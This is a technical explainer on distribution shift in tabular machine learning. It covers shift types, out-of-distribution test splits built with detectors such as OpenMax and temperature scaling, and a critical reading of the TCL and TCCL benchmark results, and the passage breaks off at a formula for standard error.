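# Distribution shift in tabular prediction: how out-of-distribution test splits are built and why they change model rankings

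## Shifted test sets and the terms used to describe them

Tabular prediction means predicting the value in one column of a table from the values in the others. In a lender's table of past loans, for example, each row is one applicant, the columns hold facts such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and the last column records whether the applicant repaid. The lender fits a model to these rows and then uses it to predict whether new applicants will repay.

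To test the model, the lender usually sets aside a random tenth of the rows, fits the model to the rest, and compares its predictions for the set-aside rows with what those people did. Suppose it predicts 88% of them correctly. The lender then starts lending in a new region, and once those loans come due, finds that the model predicted only 80% of the applicants there correctly. The model is the same, but the applicants in the new region differ from those in the table. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The random tenth could not have exposed the problem, because those rows come from the same pool as the training rows. A shifted test set consists of rows deliberately chosen to differ from the training rows, in an attempt to expose the problem early.

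(Strictly speaking, the lender has a shift problem even at home. The table holds only people whom the lender approved, since nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, note that credit scoring has its own name for this difficulty, "reject inference".)

### Covariate, label and concept shift

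It helps to treat the rows as random draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x stands for the input columns and y for the target, here repaid or not. There are two ways to take this distribution apart:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

In the loan table, p(x) is how common each sort of applicant is, and p(y|x) is the repayment rate among applicants of a given sort. p(y) is the overall repayment rate, and p(x|y) is how common each sort of applicant is among repayers and among defaulters. Moreno-Torres and colleagues count any difference in p(x, y) between training and test as a shift. The named kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

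To keep the arithmetic easy, this example reduces the table to a single input, income band. The home region has 1,000 applicants. Of the 500 with high incomes, 450 repay (90%); of the 500 with low incomes, 300 repay (60%). A model fitted for accuracy on this table predicts "repaid" for everyone, because more than half of each band repays, and it is right 75% of the time. The examples that follow apply this model to three invented new regions.

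| Region | Share with high income | High-income applicants who repay | Low-income applicants who repay | Accuracy of the home model | Accuracy of the best rule for that region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 90% | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| Label shift | 40% | 75% | 33% | 50% | 70% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |

Covariate shift is a change in p(x). In the strict version, p(y|x) stays the same, as in the table, where the new region has more low-income applicants but each band repays at the same rate as before. The model's accuracy falls by nine points because more of the applicants are hard to predict, and no other rule that uses only income band would do better.

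Label shift is a change in p(y). The strict version, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, also holds p(x|y) fixed. At home, 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have high incomes. If those percentages stay the same but the default rate rises to half, 1,000 applicants will include 300 repayers and 100 defaulters with high incomes, and 200 repayers and 400 defaulters with low ones. The repayment rate within each income band has therefore dropped. This holds in general, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists p(y|x) among the things that change under this kind of shift. The strict version makes most sense when y causes x. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook D2L, uses the example of diagnosis, where a disease causes the symptoms and may become more or less common. The loan example is a bit forced, since income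 presumably affects repayment and not the other way round.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), which some papers call a Y|X-shift. In the table, low-income applicants repay 40% of the time instead of 60%. Perhaps the region's one large employer has closed, and the lender has no column for employer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that such missing columns make concept shift especially common in tables. The home model's rule is now out of date, but a lender who knew the new repayment rates could get back to 75% accuracy. Incomes in this region are distributed exactly as they are at home, so the lender can't detect the change from the applications before the loans come due. D2L gives an extreme example in which every label flips but the inputs stay the same, so nobody could tell from the inputs that the labels had changed.

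Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, use the three names loosely, for any change in p(x), p(y) or p(y|x) respectively, and expect almost every real shift to be an unknown mixture. In this loose sense, the strict covariate shift in the table is also a label shift, because the overall repayment rate fell from 75% to 66%. The loose sense is more practical for real data, where nobody can hold the other distributions fixed.

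Concept shift is also hard to identify when applicants in the new region have higher incomes than anyone in the home table, because there is no home repayment rate to compare theirs with. Liu and colleagues therefore compare p(y|x) only where the two sets of inputs overlap, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) calls the usual definition of concept shift "ill-defined" when they don't. This matters for any test set whose rows were chosen because they are unlike the training rows.

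### ID, OOD and the shift gap

Rows from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and rows from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A proper shifted benchmark needs training rows, ID test rows and OOD test rows. The ID test rows have to be held out of training, or the ID score will overstate how well the model predicts new ID rows.

The shift gap is the OOD score minus the ID score. The lender's model has 88% ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy, so its gap is −8 points. Some papers instead subtract the OOD score from the ID score and report the same drop as +8, so it helps to check which score is lower.

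A model with a small gap can still be the worse choice, although people often read a small gap as robustness. If the lender's model is A, and a second model, B, gets 79% on the ID rows and 76% on the OOD rows, B's gap is only −3 points. But B is less accurate than A on both sets, so a lender in the new region should still choose A. A coin toss is right half the time on both sets, so its gap is zero. The gap also combines two causes of lost accuracy that the loan table separates, an out-of-date rule and new rows that are harder for every model. If the new rows are easier, the gap can even be positive.

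If a model C scores 86% ID and 82% OOD, A beats it by two points on the random split but trails it by two on the shifted rows. This ranking reversal is the main reason the choice of split matters when picking a model.

### The models

Linear models multiply each column by a weight and add up the results. For a yes-or-no target, logistic regression turns the sum into a probability. Linear models are simple, fast and easy to inspect, and most benchmarks include one as a baseline.

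Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "is income above 40,000?", that ends in a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations.

Neural networks pass the columns through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a nonlinear function. Training gradually adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The plain version is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). RealMLP and TabM are versions designed for tables.

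A tabular foundation model is one large network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of prediction tasks. The Kumo Tabular models were pretrained only on artificial tables. To use such a model, a lender supplies the labelled loan rows together with the new applicants, and the network outputs predictions for the applicants in a single pass, without training on the lender's table. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known families. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-boosted trees as the strongest predictors on tables for two decades, and reports that the best foundation models now perform much better than them on two broad benchmarks, TabArena and BeyondArena.

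### The scores

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. A useless model can still have fairly high accuracy. For example, predicting that everyone repays gives 75% accuracy on the home loan table.

F1 measures how well a model identifies one class, here the defaulters. Suppose a model flags 200 of the 1,000 home applicants as defaulters, and 120 of the 250 actual defaulters are among them. Its precision is 120/200 = 60% and its recall is 120/250 = 48%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.48 / (0.60 + 0.48), or about 0.53. A model that predicts that everyone repays catches no defaulters, so its F1 for that class is 0.

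ROC-AUC applies to models that output a score, such as a probability of repayment. It is the chance that a random repayer has a higher score than a random defaulter, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced BeyondArena, prefers it to accuracy because it does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

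That choice matters under shift. Suppose the home model scores high-income applicants at 0.9 and low-income applicants at 0.6, which gives it a ROC-AUC of 0.70 at home. Under the label shift in the table, accuracy falls from 75% to 50% but ROC-AUC is still 0.70, because it compares repayers with defaulters and the income mix within each group has not changed. Under the concept shift, accuracy falls to 65% but ROC-AUC rises to 0.77, because the repayment rates of the two income bands are now further apart, which makes applicants easier to rank. Whether the model got worse therefore depends on whether the lender uses it to rank applicants or to decide which ones to approve.

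For numeric targets, such as the amount that an applicant will repay, the usual measure is RMSE, the square root of the average squared error. It is in the units of the target, and lower is better. R² compares the model's squared error with the squared error of always guessing the average of the test rows:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the test average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for the constant guess. A model that does worse than the constant guess scores below 0, as both models in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) did on the OOD rows of a group of datasets. R² can also drop when the errors stay the same size but the test targets vary less. With an RMSE of 1,000 dollars, R² is 0.75 if the standard deviation of the true amounts is 2,000 dollars, and 0.36 if it is 1,250.

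### From scores to a ranking

Benchmarks compare many models on many tables, and averaging accuracy on one table with RMSE in dollars on another makes little sense. Comparing ranks avoids this problem. The benchmark orders the models from best to worst on each table, and a model's average rank is the mean of its positions, so lower is better. To test whether differences between models are more than chance, Demšar (2006) recommended non-parametric tests in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, including the Friedman test, which uses these ranks.

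Elo, a rating system best known from chess, treats every table as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. The ratings R then have to fit the pattern of wins, with

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a 400-point lead in Elo means ten wins for every loss, or a win rate of about 91%. Only differences in Elo are meaningful. TabArena assigns 1,000 points to a random forest (an average over many separately grown trees) with default settings, while BeyondArena assigns 1,000 to a default XGBoost, so ratings from the two can't be compared directly. TabArena also fits all ratings jointly, so, as *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, adding one new model can change the ratings of models whose predictions have stayed the same.

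Average rank and Elo both ignore the size of a win. If one of two models wins on two tables by a tenth of a percentage point and loses on a third table by fifteen points, it has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67) and an Elo lead of about 120, but most people would prefer the other model. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, added a hypothetical model to TabArena that came sixth on every table, and it ranked first overall on both Elo and average rank. Some papers therefore lead with a measure that reflects the size of wins, as *TabICLv2* (2026) does with improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the given model's.

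A shifted benchmark ranks models by their out-of-distribution scores, so whatever affects those scores also affects the ranking. Two models can swap places because of a real difference in how well they predict new rows, or because of a few wins by very small margins.

### Ways to build a shifted test set

*Continual Contrastive Learning on Tabular Data with Out of Distribution* (2025) divides a single table with an OOD detector, which scores how unlike the training data each row appears. The ordinary rows are used for training and the unusual ones for testing. A search algorithm can also look for a division that makes the two sides differ, or a simple rule can reserve a region of the inputs for testing, such as all incomes above 80,000. A domain split uses a recorded attribute such as region or school. For example, a home-equity loan task from Gardner and colleagues divides applicants by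 an outside estimate of their risk. A temporal split trains on earlier loans and tests on later ones. A grouped split keeps all the rows of one entity on the same side, so that every customer or branch in the test set is new to the model.

None of these methods determines which distribution shifts. A University of Pennsylvania lecture note, *distribution shift*, calls shifts over time or between groups "an orthogonal property". In the loan table, for example, applicants from a later year may differ in income, in overall repayment rate and in repayment rate within each income band, all at once. *Beyond IID* bases the choice between a random and a shifted split on how the model will be used. An auditor looking for bad loans among those already on the books can test on a random sample, because the rows to check come from the same pool as the training rows. A lender deciding on next month's applications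 should test on applications made after those in the training set.

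## How an out-of-distribution detector splits one table into training and test data

A lender whose table has no region or date column to split on can use an OOD detector to choose the test rows. Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public tables in *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*. Six have classes as targets, such as Adult, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Four have numeric targets, such as California Housing, which is used to predict a district's median house price.

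### The procedure

Written as an algorithm, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the table. (Ginanjar and colleagues do not list this step, but both of their detectors need a classifier's outputs.)
2. Run a detector on every row to get its OOD score. They used a detector called OpenMax on six tables and one called temperature scaling on the other four.
3. Normalise, which means dividing a list of numbers by its overall size. The L1 norm measures size by the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm by the square root of the sum of squares.
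4. Plot the scores and choose a threshold by eye, somewhere along the tail.
5. Train on the rows on the ordinary side of the threshold and test on the rows beyond it. The training side should be larger.
6. Fit a linear model to the training rows and confirm that it does worse on the test rows.

On all ten tables, the linear model did worse on the OOD rows than with a random split. On the six classification tables, its accuracy averaged 50% with a random split and 31% on the OOD rows. The drop ranged from 5 points on Higgs Small to 52 points on Adult. On the four regression tables, R² was between 0.04 and 0.33 with a random split and negative on the OOD rows. On California Housing it fell to −6.03, which means the squared error was about seven times that of always guessing the average price of the test rows.

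On Adult, the linear model classified only 27% of the OOD rows correctly, which is worse than guessing at random between the two classes. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so the model's 78% accuracy on random rows is barely better than always predicting that class. Presumably the OOD rows are mostly high earners, in which case the split changed the mix of targets as well as the inputs.

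### Temperature scaling

Both detectors start from a classifier's logits. A logit is the number that the last layer of the network gives to a class, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, ..., z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + ... + exp(z_K))

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. Its original purpose is calibration. Researchers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy on labelled validation rows, so that predictions with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. According to PyTorch-OOD's *Detectors*, the documentation of the software library that Ginanjar and colleagues cite for both detectors, the OOD score is then the negative of the confidence:

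score = −max_j softmax(z/T)_j

The least confident rows therefore count as the most OOD.

With two classes, changing the temperature T never changes the order of the rows by confidence. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂|/T)), which rises with the gap between the logits at any T. For example, two rows with logits (2.0, 0) and (0.3, 0) have confidences of 0.88 and 0.57 at T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.54 at T = 2. So if the lender sends the least confident 10% of rows to the test set, T has no effect, and the split is the same as a split on plain confidence. With a fixed cut-off, T does affect the split. If the cut-off is 0.75, the row (2.0, 0) stays in training at T = 1 and moves to the test set at T = 2.

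With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change which example has the higher confidence. The logits (10, 9, 0) and (1.8, 0, 0) give confidences of 0.73 and 0.75 at T = 1, but 0.62 and 0.55 at T = 2.

Rows with low confidence lie near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other. That boundary can run through the most crowded part of the table. In the home loan table, 90% of high-income and 60% of low-income applicants repay, so a model that has learned these rates has a confidence of 0.9 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. A threshold of 0.75 would put the 500 high-income applicants in the training set and the 500 low-income applicants in the test set. A linear model fitted to the training rows predicts "repaid" for everyone, so it is right for 90% of the training rows but only 60% of the test rows, and the split passes the check in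 step 6.

But low-income applicants make up half of the table, so the detector has not found unusual rows. They are OOD relative to the new training set only because the split removed everyone like them from it. A model trained on the whole table would also get 60% of them right, so the entire 30-point drop occurs because these rows are harder to predict. Splitting on low confidence nearly guarantees such a drop, so step 6 is a weak check.

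### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed OpenMax for image classifiers that meet an object of a class missing from their training data. An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the classes it knows, so it may label a picture of rocks "baseball". OpenMax adds an "unknown" class:

1. For each class, take the training rows that the classifier gets right and average their lists of logits. This gives the class mean.
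2. Measure how far each of these rows is from its class mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances (the largest 20 in Bendale and Boult's experiments). The result is a function F_j(d) that is near 0 for an ordinary distance d and near 1 for a remote one.
3. For a new row, rank the classes by logit and shrink the logits of the top α classes. The class ranked i keeps a share w_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_i(d_i) of its logit, where d_i is the row's distance from that class's mean.
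4. Add up everything that step 3 removed, and make the total the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits.

(The formula printed in the paper has the Weibull term reversed, which would shrink the logits of ordinary rows the most. The version here matches the method's purpose.) Bendale and Boult reject an input if its most probable class is "unknown" or has too low a probability. A detector-based split uses the unknown class's output as the OOD score.

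With two classes and α = 2, only the top class shrinks, by at most half. An ordinary row with logits (2.0, 0) then has an unknown probability of 0.11. If the row is as remote as possible, with F = 1, half of its top logit moves to the unknown class and the probability rises to 0.42. But the row (0.3, 0) scores 0.30 even at a perfectly ordinary distance, because the unknown class always keeps some probability when the other logits are small. The confident row overtakes it only when F passes about 0.7. Used this way, OpenMax combines remoteness with plain indecision. (PyTorch-OOD describes the score as the unknown class's "pseudo-activation". If that means the logit before the softmax, both ordinary rows score 0 and the indecision drops out.)

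On images, temperature scaling and OpenMax both perform close to plain confidence. The usual measure is again ROC-AUC, here for ranking OOD inputs above ID ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) lists results for four image datasets, each with a near and a far set of OOD images. Temperature scaling beat plain confidence by at most 0.02, and OpenMax ranged from 0.04 below it to 0.04 above.

### What the papers leave unstated

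*Continual Contrastive Learning on Tabular Data with Out of Distribution*, by the same group, used the same detector and norm on eight of the ten tables. Neither paper gives enough detail to rebuild the splits.

It is unclear how these detectors were applied to regression tables such as California Housing, which has prices but no class labels. OpenMax needs class labels to compute its class means, and temperature scaling needs them to fit T. The researchers may have cut the prices into bands and treated each band as a class. The least confident rows would then be districts with a predicted price near the edge of a band, and different bands would produce a different test set.

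It is also unclear which rows were used to train the classifier and fit the detector. According to PyTorch-OOD's instructions, detectors should be fitted on in-distribution data, but nobody knows which rows those are before the split. If the researchers fitted both on the full table and then scored the same rows, the classifier was trained on the label of every row it scored. That tends to raise its confidence and can make odd rows look ordinary. A cleaner method would be to divide the table into ten parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other nine.

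It's also unclear how the researchers normalised the scores. The threshold for Covertype, a table of forest land plots with seven tree types as classes, is −0.035. With seven classes the highest probability is at least 1/7, so the score can't be above −0.14, however the inputs or logits are normalised. The researchers must therefore have rescaled the scores, over either the whole table or one batch at a time. If they did it by batch, whether a row went into the training or test set depended on which other rows were in its batch. The threshold for Yahoo, a table of search results, is +0.00146, and dividing a negative score by a norm can't produce a positive number.

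The row counts in the second paper raise another question.

| Table | Rows in the full table | Detector | Training rows | OOD test rows | OOD share of the full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | OpenMax | 31,820 | 9,067 | 18.6% |
| Helena | 65,196 | OpenMax | 41,724 | 13,040 | 20.0% |
| Aloi | 108,000 | OpenMax | 85,982 | 522 | 0.5% |
| Covertype | 581,012 | Temperature scaling | 464,304 | 631 | 0.1% |
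| California Housing | 20,640 | OpenMax | 15,665 | 1,058 | 5.1% |
| Year | 515,345 | OpenMax | 370,972 | 51,630 | 10.0% |
| Yahoo | 709,877 | Temperature scaling | 473,134 | 165,660 | 23.3% |
| Microsoft | 1,200,192 | Temperature scaling | 957,079 | 3,843 | 0.3% |

Both papers define the ID and OOD rows as making up the whole table, with all the ID rows used for training. But on every table except Yahoo, the training count is only 80% of the rows left after removing the OOD rows. For California Housing, for example, 0.8 × (20,640 − 1,058), rounded down, is 15,665. The other fifth of the ID rows may have gone into a validation set. The Yahoo counts are the sizes of the official training and test sets of the Yahoo ranking challenge, so they may not describe a detector's split.

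In the table, a cutoff "somewhere along the tail" puts one row in 900 of Covertype in the test set, but one in five of Helena. A quantile rule, such as always taking the top 5% of scores, would at least make the splits comparable.

Finally, the choice of rows probably depends on chance. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, retrained image classifiers with different random seeds. One network's accuracy hardly changed (92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points), but the score of a nearest-neighbour detector that used its features varied by up to 44 points out of 100. They did not test tables, but anyone who publishes a detector-based split should also publish the row numbers, since rerunning the procedure may select different rows.

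### Scores of distance and density

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorts detectors into four families. Classification-based detectors, such as temperature scaling, use a classifier's outputs. Distance-based detectors measure how far a row is from the training data, and density-based detectors estimate how common rows like it are. Reconstruction-based detectors compress a row, rebuild it and measure the error.

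Four detectors of distance or density are easy to run directly on the columns of a table:

- **k-nearest neighbours** uses the distance from a row to the most similar rows, either the single nearest one or an average over, say, ten.
- **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a row is from the average, allowing for the spread of each column and the correlations between columns.
- **Isolation forest** cuts the data at random values of random columns until each row is alone. Unusual rows need fewer cuts.
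- **Kernel density** puts a small bump on every training row and adds up the bumps at the point in question. A low total means that few rows are nearby.

None of these needs a classifier in this form, so they work on regression tables without any bands.

To see how the choice of score matters, suppose that the lender records only income and debt, measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that the model's logit for "repays" is 2 × income − debt, against 0 for "defaults". Here are four invented applicants:

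| Applicant | Income | Debt | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in both | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Somewhat above average in both | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.1 |
| Low income, high debt | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 4.7 |
| Enormous income and debt | 6 | 6 | 0.998 | 6.3 |

A split on Mahalanobis distance sends the average applicant to the test set last, whereas a split on low confidence sends that applicant first. The Mahalanobis split starts with the applicant whose income and debt are enormous, followed by the one with low income and high debt. Neither of the second applicant's figures is unusual on its own, but hardly anyone else has that combination. Nearest neighbours and kernel density would also find this applicant, because few rows are close. An isolation forest would probably need a few more cuts to isolate them, since it cuts one column at a time.

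Distance-based detectors give a column unrelated to repayment as much weight as income. With nearest neighbours or kernel density, a column in dollars will also outweigh a column in years unless the lender rescales both. Good results on standard tests are not enough to choose a detector. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) examined ADBench, the usual benchmark for outlier detection in tables, and concluded that its 57 datasets mostly contain outliers that stand out in many columns at once, like random noise. Such outliers favour nearest neighbours, which treats all columns alike and may do worse on a row that is unusual in only two of its fifty columns. Their own collection of 2,446 tables covers a wider range of outliers.

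### Whether detectors find unfamiliar rows in tables

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, ran an early test on intensive-care records. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, using 21,139 stays from a Boston hospital and 38,072 from hospitals across the United States. Before training, they removed one group of patients, such as newborns, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy. After training, they checked whether the models' uncertainty separated that group from ordinary test patients. It did for newborns, who differed from the other patients in more columns than any other group. For the other groups, every uncertainty score failed, including those of a temperature-scaled network. Two density-style detectors also performed poorly, though less so.

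The other experiment multiplied one randomly chosen column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. A useful detector should spot the corrupted rows more easily as the factor grows. For most models, the ROC-AUC instead fell to well below 0.5, so the models were more confident about corrupted rows than about real ones. This can happen in a linear model because an extreme value pushes the logit far from zero, as in the example of the applicant with enormous income and debt.

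*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a confidence score measures whether a model is unsure which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from another distribution. It also questions the use of distances computed on a classifier's internal features, because in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can have overlapping features.

When a test hides one class from a model, the hidden rows can come from both familiar and unfamiliar entities. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied tabular foundation models, which read the labelled rows as context. They hid one class from the context and asked detectors to pick out its rows. Here, as in most detection research, "OOD rows" means the rows of the hidden class, not the rows a detector chooses. On six tasks from the BeyondArena benchmark, 62–92% of these OOD rows came from entities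 already in the training split. For instance, a marketplace listing might belong to an unseen product category but come from a seller whose other listings are in the context.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the in-distribution (ID) test rows from familiar entities with ID rows from new entities. The ROC-AUC of all eight detectors fell by 0.05 to 0.16, and their ranking changed. In a further comparison, 13 of 14 detectors scored known-class rows from new entities as more out-of-distribution than those from familiar ones. On one table of gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar people, 0.76 for the hidden gesture and 0.51 for new people making known gestures. A split that put the least confident rows in the test data would therefore have picked the new people before the hidden gesture.

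Confidence did much worse than distance at finding the hidden class. Over 14 tables on which all test rows came from new entities, the average ROC-AUC was 0.57 for confidence and between 0.70 and 0.74 for nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance and isolation forest. On three tables, confidence was worse than guessing, with a ROC-AUC between 0.13 and 0.23, and rows far from the context had higher confidence than rows close to it. This is somewhat surprising, because Wu and colleagues show, in a simplified mathematical model of how foundation models predict, that confidence should fall back towards the prior class shares as a row moves away from the context.

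Their own method, CCD, uses the context to learn how rows of known classes score when their entity is new. It removes one group of entities from the context, scores their rows using the rest, and repeats this for the other groups. CCD then expresses three distances and the confidence relative to these reference scores. It gives more weight to distances that react little to new entities, and it counts confidence only to the extent that it stays above 0.9 on the removed rows. The combined score had an average ROC-AUC of 0.82.

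An out-of-distribution detector scores each row separately, and an unusual row can come from an ordinary customer. In a table of loans, a detector-based split can therefore put a customer's most unusual loan in the test set and leave the same customer's other loans in training. A lender who wants to know how well a model predicts for new customers would have to put all of a customer's loans on the same side of the split.

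Unfamiliar rows aren't always harder to predict either. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that detectors which compare only the inputs also flag benign shifts, where the inputs change but accuracy does not suffer. Their method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of a foundation model to give different predictions for a batch of new rows while still predicting a small set of labelled ID rows correctly. If the model can easily do both, its accuracy has probably dropped on that batch. On 14 datasets, some of them made from images, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on benign ones. However, it assesses each batch as a whole, so it can't select individual rows for a test set.

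## What models scored on detector-based splits

Two studies, both from the same group, have compared models on detector-based splits. Ginanjar and colleagues proposed TCL (tabular contrastive learning) and compared it with twelve other methods on ten tables. In *Continual Contrastive Learning on Tabular Data with Out of Distribution*, the group extended TCL to TCCL (the extra C stands for "continual") and tested it on eight of the ten tables, leaving out Jannis and Higgs Small. In each study the group's own method did best overall.

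### TCL, TCCL and their competitors

TCL first trains an encoder, a network that turns each row into a list of numbers (a code), without using the target. It makes two copies of each row, adds random noise to both, and encodes them. A decoder then tries to rebuild the row from its code. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the squared difference between the rebuilt row and the original
- the squared difference between the codes of the two copies
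- the squared dot product of the codes, divided by a constant

The researchers hope that an encoder that ignores noise will also handle unusual rows better. (The last two terms conflict for two copies of the same row, because identical codes have a dot product of zero only if they are all zeros. The first term prevents the encoder from producing all-zero codes.) After training, the researchers discard the decoder and fit an ordinary predictor, such as logistic regression or an MLP, to the codes.

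TCCL adds another round of training, in which it retrains the encoder on a sample of ID rows mixed with a sample of OOD rows. It uses a Fisher matrix, an estimate of how much the model's output depends on each weight, to limit how much the encoder forgets. But the OOD rows are the test set, and the other models train only on ID rows, so only TCCL trains on the kind of rows that decide the ranking. The paper does not state how many OOD rows are in the sample, whether the retraining uses their labels, or whether the same rows count towards the score. Adapting to new rows without their labels is reasonable, since a lender has the applications from a new region long before the loans come due, but a fair test would give the other models the same chance.

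The competitors include seven neural networks. One is a plain MLP. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry each layer's input past the layer, and FT-Transformer (FT-T) turns every column into a vector and learns which columns should influence which. AutoInt works similarly to FT-T, DCN2 multiplies columns together, GrowNet boosts small networks instead of trees, and TabR-MLP looks up similar training rows. The other competitors are two earlier contrastive methods, SubTab and SCARF, and three boosted-tree models, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Ginanjar and colleagues tuned the seven networks extensively, which took five days for the Yahoo and Microsoft datasets, but they describe no tuning for the boosted trees.

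### The scores

These are the linear model's scores on each table, as accuracy for the first six and R² for the last four.

| Table | Target | Detector | Random test rows | OOD rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 classes | OpenMax | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Helena | 100 classes | OpenMax | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Jannis | 4 classes | Temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Higgs Small | 2 classes | OpenMax | 0.62 | 0.57 |
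| Aloi | 1,000 classes | OpenMax | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Covertype | 7 classes | Temperature scaling | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| California Housing | number | OpenMax | 0.18 | −6.03 |
| Year | number | OpenMax | 0.17 | −0.71 |
| Yahoo | number | Temperature scaling | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Microsoft | number | Temperature scaling | 0.04 | −0.84 |

The TCL paper reports scores on both random and detector-based splits only for linear models, and the TCCL paper reports no random-split scores. Readers therefore can't calculate a shift gap for TCL, CatBoost or any other competitor from the published tables. Ginanjar and colleagues write that their experiments show a significant loss of performance in tree-based models on OOD samples, but they give no ID score for a tree-based model.

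The main results are all on OOD rows. They are F1 scores for the first six tables (higher is better) and RMSE for the last four (lower is better).

| Table | TCL | TCCL | Best competing network | CatBoost | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.782 (FT-T) | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.591 |
| Helena | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.165 (TabR-MLP) | 0.152 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Jannis | 0.575 | – | 0.574 (ResNet) | 0.533 | 0.532 | 0.432 |
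| Higgs Small | 0.758 | – | 0.753 (three tied) | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.609 |
| Aloi | 0.447 | 0.510 | 0.437 (ResNet) | – | 0.328 | 0.177 |
| Covertype | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.694 (ResNet) | 0.753 | 0.700 | 0.219 |
| California Housing | 0.843 | 0.745 | 0.867 (FT-T) | 0.827 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| Year | 6.491 | 6.329 | 6.461 (FT-T) | 6.622 | 6.867 | 6.565 |
| Yahoo | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.639 (ResNet) | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.661 |
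| Microsoft | 0.738 | 0.734 | 0.736 (ResNet) | 0.733 | 0.739 | 0.740 |

In the first study, TCL came first on four tables and never lower than third. Its average rank was 2.0. FT-T had the next best, 3.9, on the seven tables where it ran. Ginanjar and colleagues left FT-T out of the three largest tables because it needed more computing power than they had. On Adult, TCL trained in 15 seconds on a CPU, while FT-T took 1,027 seconds and ResNet 210 on a GPU. TCL's speed advantage over ResNet was smaller on the big tables, and ResNet was faster on Yahoo. Ginanjar and colleagues recommend TCL mainly to people with limited hardware, and its consistent ranks and short training times support that.

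TCCL beat TCL on all eight tables and came first on six. The group concludes that TCCL surpasses every competitor except on Adult, but CatBoost was also ahead on Microsoft, by 0.001. The competitors' scores on all eight tables match those in the TCL study to the last digit, so the TCCL study isn't a second test of the competitors.

Some of the competitors' scores probably come from failed runs. SCARF has an F1 of 0.00 on Helena and Aloi. TabR-MLP has an RMSE of 200,000 on Year, where the task is to predict a song's release year.

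LightGBM trails XGBoost on all six classification tables, by 0.33 on Adult and 0.48 on Covertype, but keeps up on the four regression tables and beats both other boosted-tree libraries on Year. The three libraries work in much the same way, and Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues note in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) that the three perform almost equally well on most tasks. A poor setting for classification or an error in computing F1 therefore seems a likelier cause than the shift. The cause matters when comparing TCL with boosted trees, because on Adult TCL beats LightGBM by 0.24 but loses to CatBoost by 0.10.

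### How many leads survive the small test sets

A score on a small test set depends partly on which rows happened to be in it. For an accuracy p on n rows, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

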